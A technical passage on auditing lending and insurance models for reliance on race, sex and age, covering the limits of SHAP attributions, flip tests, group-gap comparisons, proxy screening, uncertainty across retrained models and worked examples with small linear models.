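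A model with a known formula provides a cleaner test because we know exactly what the model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proves that for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley values of a protected attribute are all zero exactly when the model's output is unrelated to the attribute. The paper then drops the independence assumption by setting the protected attribute Z to x₁² in a model that uses only x₁. Suppose x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability and the score is x₁. The Shapley value of Z is zero if we change inputs without regard to their correlation, and people with Z = 1 and Z = 4 have the same average score. But if passing requires a score of at least 1.5, half of the people with Z = 4 pass and nobody with Z = 1 does.

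Main effects have had fewer tests of this kind. Bénard's simulation compared estimated main effects and interactions with known ones, but its features were artificial and none represented a sensitive attribute. The studies with planted signals or real census data tested related summaries instead.

### What one attribution reveals about a changed input

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not show how a model would respond if an applicant's feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every attribution method with two properties:

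- Completeness: a person's attributions add up to their prediction minus the average prediction.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients under mild conditions. In a model without interactions, these properties make a feature's attribution equal the height of its main effect at that person's value, which doesn't determine the main effect's slope.

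Suppose the reference group contains equal numbers of people aged 30, 40 and 50, and an auditor wants to know how a lender's model would treat a 40-year-old who was slightly older. Four models could assign these points for age, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | Age 30 | Age 35 | Age 40 | Age 45 | Age 50 | Attribution of age at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising around 40 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
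| Falling around 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising, and steeper after 45 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | −5 |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond differently to an extra year of age. The fourth responds like the first near age 40, where another year adds a point. Its attribution is −5 because 50-year-olds score so highly, not because the model penalizes getting older.

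The theorem turns this into a statement about tests. Suppose an auditor has a rule that looks only at the attribution and decides whether the score rises or falls with age. The rule must treat the first two models identically. If it answers "rises" with probability q, it is right with probability q about the first model and 1 − q about the second. Its two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of models exists for any two local behaviours, so in the worst case

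specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer among models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among models with the other.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature takes a range of values, with some of the reference group outside the range of changes the auditor cares about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions with any behaviour near the applicant, as the class of neural networks of reasonable size is. An auditor who knows that the model is linear can recover the feature's coefficient from the attribution whenever the applicant's value differs from the average. The proof covers SHAP with marginal averages, and the researchers expect a similar result for conditional averages but leave it to future work.

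A yes-or-no attribute falls outside the first assumption. In a model without interactions, if a share p of the reference group has A = +1, then

attribution for someone with A = +1 = (1 − p) × change in score from flipping A

When the two groups are the same size, an attribution of 3 points means that flipping A changes the score by 6. The theorem therefore does not show that SHAP is uninformative about sex when it is recorded with two values. If the model has interactions, however, the SHAP value may not reflect the effect of flipping the attribute. In the model A + Z + 2AZ, race had a SHAP value of zero for half the applicants, although flipping it changed the score of every applicant in that half.

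The worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. They found the true response by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether attributions could show the direction of the response and whether it was unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, while simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the person sometimes did much better. The tests left out categorical features, so they provide no direct evidence about race or sex.

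The researchers propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, an auditor who makes enough random queries near the applicant can detect a response of a given size with as high a probability as they want. The researchers calculate that, when ten features are changed together, about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features more than 90% of the time. For a two-valued attribute, the auditor needs only one extra query per applicant.

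If a model has no interactions, a main-effect plot for age shows how its prediction for an applicant would change with age, which a single attribution can't show. If the model does have interactions, the auditor also needs the applicant's individual curve.

### Changes in how the data record a feature

The result can also depend on whether the data record age in years or in bands. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) studied how such ordinary choices affect explanations of models of income and public health insurance. For one person, grouping ages reduced the SHAP weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37 under the same classifier and moved age from first to fifth in importance. Across the income dataset, age's rank shifted by as many as 20 places. Grouping racial categories could bring the importance of race close to zero.

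Some of these changes may be real, because in many comparisons the researchers retrained the model on the grouped data, and a model that sees only age bands can't use exact ages. But if a report gives only the rank of age, the reader can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the coding. Someone with a stake in the outcome can make attributions understate a sensitive attribute. An auditor should therefore ask for the original data and every step from application to score, and run flip tests on the application itself.

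### The attribution impossibility

When two features carry nearly the same information, a training algorithm has little reason to prefer either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: the ranking agrees with the importance scores of the model it describes.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
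- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

("Complete" has a different meaning here from the one in the theorem about changed inputs, where it concerns a sum.)

Suppose one training run produces a credit model in which income matters more than the debt-to-income ratio, and another run reverses the order. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful in this case. The argument applies to any importance score, including the variance of a main effect.

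The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues verified it by computer. To measure how often retraining reverses the order of a pair in practice, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets and examined pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models put it in the less common order. They classed 52 of the datasets (68%) as unstable.

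The 68% figure is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, not the share of rankings that are unreliable. Datasets with many features have many more chances to qualify. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. In a separate comparison, 10 of the 91 pairs in the Adult data were unstable.

The researchers call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But using so few models can also make the estimate too high. If only 5% of all possible models reversed a pair, that pair would still cross the threshold in about 8% of samples of 20 models, and a large dataset can contain hundreds of correlated pairs.

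Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a LendingClub dataset, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and no correlated pair had an unstable ranking. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, about half of the comparisons reversed when two features had equal effects, and none did when the effects differed by 0.2 around an average of 1. It is less clear how large a difference prevents reversals at higher correlations. For a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effects, the paper reports a reversal rate of 48% in one table and zero in another.

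### Are proxy audits a coin flip?

Caraker and colleagues also claim that a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination is a coin flip when features are strongly correlated. Their theorem concerns a proxy and another feature that are strongly correlated and have nearly equal importance on average across retrained models. The audit flags the proxy if SHAP ranks it above the other feature. Since each order is equally likely across training runs, the audit flags the proxy about half the time.

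The randomness here comes from training. It does not affect an audit of one fixed model. Suppose race A and address Z have a correlation of 0.98, and two training runs produce these models:

| | 4A + Z | A + 4Z |
|---|---|---|
| Feature with the larger coefficient | Race | Address |
| Change in score from flipping race | 8 points | 2 points |
| Gap between the groups' average scores | 9.96 points | 9.84 points |

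The two models give identical scores to 99% of applicants, so accuracy would hardly help a developer choose between them. The ranking of race and address depends on the training run. But if the lender uses the first model, an auditor who runs a flip test on it will always correctly find a change of 8 points. The lender can't defend that effect by pointing out that another run would have produced a model with a smaller one. Both models use race directly and have almost the same gap, so neither of these findings depends on which feature ranks first.

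The paper describes two auditors who examine the same architecture trained with different random seeds and reach opposite conclusions. Both could be right, because they are examining different models. The paper also calculates that a single audit would get all three protected attributes right only 12.5% of the time. That figure holds only if every attribute has an interchangeable proxy and the three results are independent.

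Their warning does apply to claims about a training procedure, such as "models trained this way rely more on income than on postcode", and to findings that a lender plans to reuse for next month's model. In a simulation with 6,602 rejected loan applicants and 25 models, the top reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the applicants. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. Each reason may accurately describe the model that produced it, but an applicant who acts on it may get a different one from a retrained model.

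### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them, and reporting as tied any features that remain indistinguishable. This changes only the explanation, and the lender keeps using its original model.

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. Let Δ be the average difference in importance between two features and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. To get the order of the averages right 95% of the time, an auditor needs roughly

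number of models = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

If Δ is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, that is 68 models. The paper's summary recommends at least 25 to bring the rate of reversals below 1%, and this worked on simulated data. But for two closely related features in a breast cancer dataset, the rate fell only from 45% with one model to 30% with 25. The rate was zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they had no second set of 50 to compare.

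They also suggest testing each pair by dividing the average difference by its standard error, and they treat a value above 1.96 as a sign of a stable ranking. However, such a value shows only that the average difference is probably not zero. By their formula, a pair exactly at the threshold with 25 models would still come out in the less common order in about 35% of individual models. The share of models with each order is easier to interpret and is available from the same calculation.

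Averaging across models is the wrong way to audit a deployed model. The average of 4A + Z and A + 4Z is 2.5A + 2.5Z, and flipping race changes that average score by 5 points. No applicant would receive a score from the averaged model. If the lender uses 4A + Z, flipping race changes the score by 8 points, so the average understates the effect of race by 3 points.

### Reporting uncertainty

An audit report should separate uncertainty about the deployed model from variation among models that the lender could have trained. The two differed widely in experiments by Caraker and colleagues. They ran an approximate version of SHAP 20 times on one neural network, each time with a new random reference sample of 50 people, and found that 11% of 435 feature pairs were unstable. With samples of 200 people, this fell to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable.

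For each quantity in the report, such as the average flip result, the main effect or the group gap, an auditor can use the following procedure:

1. Keep the deployed model fixed and draw a new sample of applicants, with replacement, from the original sample. Recompute the quantity, repeat at least 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If some people applied more than once, draw people instead of applications.
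2. If the software estimates attributions by random sampling, repeat the calculation with new random samples. Increase the number of samples until the results differ by less than the smallest effect that matters.
3. Repeat the analysis with each defensible reference distribution and list the results separately.
4. Retrain the model at least 25 times, each time with a new seed and a resampled training set. Evaluate all the models on the same applicants, and report the range of results and the share of models with each sign or order.
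5. Repeat the retraining with other reasonable ways of coding the sensitive attribute and its likely proxies, such as age in years and age in bands.

Changing only the seed in the fourth step is not enough. When Caraker and colleagues turned off random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a common program for boosted trees, 50 seeds produced 50 identical rankings. When they trained on different subsets of the data, 45 pairs of features became unstable. Keeping the evaluation data fixed also helps. In another experiment, 162 pairs were unstable when each model had its own test set and 102 when all the models shared one.

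If the lender in the example uses 4A + Z, the report might state that flipping race changes every score by 8 points in the deployed model, and by 2 to 8 points across retrained versions. The first figure is relevant to how the lender has treated its applicants. The range indicates what could happen when the lender next updates the model, and whether it could have chosen an equally accurate model that uses race less.

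A result of zero also needs a margin of error. If an auditor flips the attribute for n randomly chosen applicants and no score changes, up to about 3/n of the population could still be affected, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 applicants, that upper limit is about one person in a thousand.

Finally, the auditor can test the whole procedure by planting a known effect, as Adebayo and colleagues did with images. For example, the auditor can add A, coded as −1 or +1, to the deployed model's output. Every flip result (the score with A = +1 minus the score with A = −1) should then rise by exactly 2 points. If the groups are equal in size, the main effect of A should rise by 1 point for one group and fall by 1 point for the other. Adding AZ instead plants an interaction, which should change the flip results by 2 points in opposite directions at the two addresses. As a control, the auditor can add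 a column of random values that the model never receives and check that the procedure reports no direct use of it. If any of these checks fails, the auditor should fix the procedure before interpreting its results for the original model.

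## A complete audit of four small models

Four versions of the small model are enough to show which measures detect which kinds of reliance on race. Let the correlation between race (A) and address (Z) be 0.8, so that 90% of applicants have the same sign for both. Out of 1,000 applicants, 450 have A = +1 and Z = +1, 450 have A = −1 and Z = −1, and 50 have each of the two mixed combinations.

| Model | Generalized main effect of A | Conditional main effect of A | Group gap | Average change in flip test | Total index of A, Z held at observed values |
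|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Z | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| AZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8A − Z | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

*The main effects are coefficients of A. The flip test column gives the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. The last column is the independent total index.*

In the first model, everyone with A = +1 scores 1 and everyone else scores −1, wherever they live. All five measures detect this dependence on race. The total index is only 0.36 because address nearly determines race, but flipping race still changes every score by 2 points.

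In the second model, two neighbours of different races always get the same score, so flipping A changes no one's score. But 450 of the 500 people with A = +1 live in the half of the city where the model adds a point, compared with 50 of the 500 people with A = −1. The groups' average scores are therefore +0.8 and −0.8.

The third model gives people a point if they live in the half where their own group is the majority, and takes a point away if they don't. In each group, 90% gain a point and 10% lose one, so the averages are equal and both main effects are zero. Yet changing anyone's race would change their score by 2 points.

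The last model gives a person with A = +1 a score 1.6 points higher than a neighbour with A = −1. Address has the opposite effect and exactly offsets this in the group averages, so both groups average zero, but decisions can still differ between them. The 450 people with A = +1 and Z = +1 score −0.2, and the 450 with A = −1 and Z = −1 score +0.2. If the lender approves scores above zero, it approves 10% of the group that gets extra points for race and 90% of the other group. An auditor should therefore measure the group gap in decisions as well as in scores.

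The generalized main effect misses Z and AZ, and the conditional main effect misses AZ and 0.8A − Z, so an auditor who plotted both would still clear AZ. The flip test finds the three models that use race directly, and the gap in average scores finds the two with unequal averages. Together, these two tests flag all four models.

### The order of tests

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend fixing every design choice before examining the data, because an auditor who picks tests or limits afterwards loses control of the rate of false alarms. Their protocol covers regression tests of prices, but its early steps suit any audit. With the flip test added, a workable order is:

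1. Write down the audit question, the sensitive attribute, the legitimate factors, the outcome to measure and the largest acceptable difference. Choose the sample and the reference distribution.
2. Score all the applicants within a short period and record the model version, in case the company updates the model during the audit.
3. If the attribute is an input, flip it for every applicant. Record each change with its sign, the largest change and the number of decisions that change.
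4. Compare the groups' average scores and approval rates.
5. Choose a follow-up test from the combined results.
6. Compute main effects and interactions last, to describe an effect that the earlier tests have found.

Barach also starts with individual decisions, but recommends deriving the group report from them. This doesn't work in general. With model Z, the groups' average scores differ even though changing A alters no individual's score. With 0.8A − Z, changing A alters individual scores, but the groups' averages are equal. Barach's results for a model trained on COMPAS data are similar to those for Z. Reversing every decision that depended directly on race raised the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions only from 0.645 to 0.703.

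Individual results are still the best guide to which cases need human review. The two scores for each candidate identify exactly who would have advanced but for their sex, race or age, so no ranking is needed. These cases make up only 0.9% of all decisions on the Adult data. Barach ranked those decisions by the size of the score change, and reviewing the top 5% found 55% of these candidates.

### Reading the results together

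| Flip test | Gap in average scores | Likely explanation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores change, mostly in one direction | Yes | Direct use, perhaps with proxies as well | Average out the attribute and measure the remaining gap |
| No change | Yes | Proxies, or legitimate differences between the groups | Split the gap by feature, then compare scores with actual outcomes |
| Scores change in both directions | No | An interaction | Sort the changes by the other features |
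| Scores change in one direction | No | Direct use that other features offset | Average out the attribute and measure the gap again |
| No change | No | No reliance, or proxies that cancel | Compare matched pairs and smaller subgroups |

The auditor averages out race by scoring each applicant with both values of A and taking the mean. For f = A, the gap falls from 2 to 0. For f = 0.5A + 0.5Z, it falls from 1.8 to 0.8, and the remaining gap comes from address.

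*CAFP* (2026) proposes the same averaging as a remedy. Averaging removes all dependence on the attribute if the other features are independent of the attribute, and the paper states that it still reduces the dependence otherwise. But the group gap can grow. For example, averaging turns 0.8A − Z, which has no gap, into −Z, which scores people with A = +1 an average of 1.6 points lower. A lender should check the gap under the averaged model before adopting it.

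For f = AZ, sorting the flip results by address separates the gains from the losses.

A gap without direct use is harder to interpret. Huang and Hooker screen for proxies by regressing prices on a suspected proxy and the legitimate factors, then adding race and checking how much the proxy's coefficient changes. This test gives the wrong answer in the small model. For f = Z, the coefficient of address is 1 with or without race, so the test finds no proxy. For f = A, it falls from 0.8 to 0, so the test flags address even though the model does not use it. The change always equals the coefficient of race in the second regression multiplied by the proxy's slope in a regression of race on the proxy and the legitimate factors. If the proxy and the legitimate factors fully explain the price, the coefficient of race is zero, so the proxy's coefficient does not change.

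The test is more informative when the auditor uses actual outcomes, such as insurance claims, instead of prices. Suppose an insurer sets prices by address (Z). If claims depend only on race (A), the coefficient of address falls from 0.8 to 0 when the auditor adds race to the regression, so address predicts claims only as a stand-in for race. If claims depend only on address, the coefficient doesn't change.

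### When both tests find nothing

A model can pass both tests and still treat part of a group badly. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) examined a simulated hiring model that uses hair length and work experience but has no gender input. The model was trained to equalize the hiring rates of men and women. To look for differences in treatment despite the equal rates, they paired each woman with a similar man using optimal transport, which matches two groups to minimize the total distance between partners.

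The model hired some women while rejecting their male counterparts, and did the reverse for others. The first group of women tended to have much longer hair than the second. The model may therefore have raised the hiring rate for women by favouring long hair, which would have disadvantaged women with short hair.

Matched pairs also help when a model's results differ between groups but it has no sensitive attribute to flip. In a test on Chicago arrest records, Black and colleagues deliberately built a risk model that relied heavily on narcotics arrests, which correlate with race. Of the 3,683 Black people it classed as high risk, 1,290 had white partners it classed as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people it classed as low risk had white partners it classed as high risk.

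Matching introduces errors. When Black and colleagues matched two samples from the same population, about 3% of people in each direction still had partners with a different prediction. The pairs also depend on how the auditor measures distance, and partners may differ in ways that justify different decisions. The researchers therefore treat the results as a starting point for further investigation.

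### What the report may say

Each pattern supports some statements and not others:

| Model | Supported by the results | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| A | Changing race alone changes every score by 2 points | The lender intended to discriminate |
| Z | Changing race alone changes no score, but the groups' averages differ by 1.6 points | The model is free of racial disparities, or uses address because it reveals race |
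| AZ | Changing race raises scores at some addresses and lowers them at others | Race has no effect because the averages are equal |
| 0.8A − Z | The model adds points for A = +1, and address offsets them on average | The groups have equal chances of approval |

A claim that a gap is acceptably small needs positive evidence, because a small study may miss a large gap. Huang and Hooker use three verdicts. The model passes if the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the agreed limits, and fails if it lies entirely outside them. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", and more data is needed.

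The auditor can plan for this with a pilot study. Suppose a pilot of 500 applicants gives a standard error of 1 point, the limit is 3 points and the true gap is probably about 1 point. By Huang and Hooker's formula, the full audit needs about 770 applicants for an 80% chance of a pass. If the audit uses regression, the standard errors must reflect that a pricing model always gives the same quote for the same inputs. In Huang and Hooker's study, the correct standard error of the racial gap ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual one.

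That study covered 34 car insurers in Illinois and used quotes for one standard driver. After adjustment for average claims costs and for location in Chicago, ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white had premiums $34 to $158 a year higher. All 34 insurers failed, but the one with the smallest gap failed under only one limit. Its price ratio of 1.09 was well within the limit based on the four-fifths rule, but its $34 gap exceeded 5% of the average premium ($18.51). A report should therefore give the result for each limit. The data describe ZIP codes, so they can't show how an insurer treated individual customers of different races.

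Reports on individual decisions should give the measured change in score rather than an itemized explanation. Barach describes a rejected candidate whose score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 when sex, race and age were changed to their privileged values. The explanation, from a linear approximation, listed deductions of 9.83 points for sex, 7.16 for age and 4.52 for race, which account for only 21.5 points of the 38.2-point increase. Changing each attribute separately, and then in combination, would give the auditor a breakdown based on the model itself.

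### Missing group data

An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race can run the flip test but can't measure the group gap, and only the group gap flags f = Z.

Auditors can give each person a weight in every group equal to the estimated probability of belonging to it, instead of assigning each person to the most probable group. If they estimate race from address alone, the weights recover the true gap of 1.6 for f = Z, while assignment gives 2. But for f = A, whose true gap is 2, the weights give 1.28 and assignment gives 1.6. Auditors can't choose the better method without knowing how the model works.

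The errors can be just as large in practice. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a comparison on small-business loans in which the weighting method produced an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when researchers estimated race from images. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that the standard name-and-address method assumes surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which is often untrue.

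Xin and colleagues recommend treating results based on estimated race as diagnostic rather than definitive. They also describe methods that compute the range of gaps consistent with the available data. If that range includes both zero and a gap above the limit, the right verdict is "insufficient information".

### Implausible applicants

Flip tests can create applicants who match no real person, and *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own method. For example, the Adult data contain no men recorded as "Wife" and no women recorded as "Husband", according to *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), so flipping only a married person's sex can produce a combination absent from the data.

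*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that a random forest may base its prediction for an unusual combination of two features on people who differ from it in both. The auditor could change "Husband" to "Wife" along with sex, but this measures the effect of both inputs. That result is best reported separately from the result of changing only sex for unmarried people, whose records remain plausible after the change.

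For a continuous attribute such as age, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer a way to generate realistic changes:

1. Replace each feature's values with normal scores that preserve their order.
2. Predict each person's score for age from their other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors between people and add them back.
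4. Convert the results back to ages.

The method then usually gives someone with a pension another age at which people have pensions. The new records follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal. The method suits sex and race less well, because two categories have no meaningful order to preserve.

Good proxies for age shrink both these realistic changes and the independent total index, so the auditor should also report the size of direct changes for plausible applicants.

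### Many features and several proxies

The number of features hardly affects the flip test or the group gap, but it complicates the search for proxies. If an auditor tests 20 harmless features at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Huang and Hooker advise correcting for the number of proxies tested at each company. The simplest correction divides 5% by 20, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each feature.

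Testing proxies one at a time can also miss them. Suppose a dataset records address as both a postcode and a district, and each exactly determines the other. Holding one fixed also fixes the other, so each has an independent total index of zero even if the model is f = Z. The indices from Bénesse and colleagues also apply to groups of features. With race held at its observed values, the index for the two address features together is 0.36.

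*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, gives members of the disadvantaged group the reference group's values for all the suspected proxies at once and measures how far the predictions move. Legitimate risk factors move predictions too, so the method subtracts the change in a matched control setting that has no disparity. A lender's data rarely include such a control, so an auditor would probably have to simulate one.

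Two proxies can also cancel each other out, as fitness and income did in the health-insurance example from Ghosh and colleagues. Such a model can pass both the flip test and the group-gap test, so splitting the gap by feature is useful even when the total gap is zero.

All these tests depend on the auditor's list of suspected proxies. When Barach reversed every decision on the Adult data that depended directly on sex, race or age, the ratio of women's to men's rates of favourable decisions rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features classed as merit, such as education and working hours, which also correlate with the protected attributes. An auditor who finds such a gap should add those features to the list and test whether their links with job performance justify the weight the model gives them.
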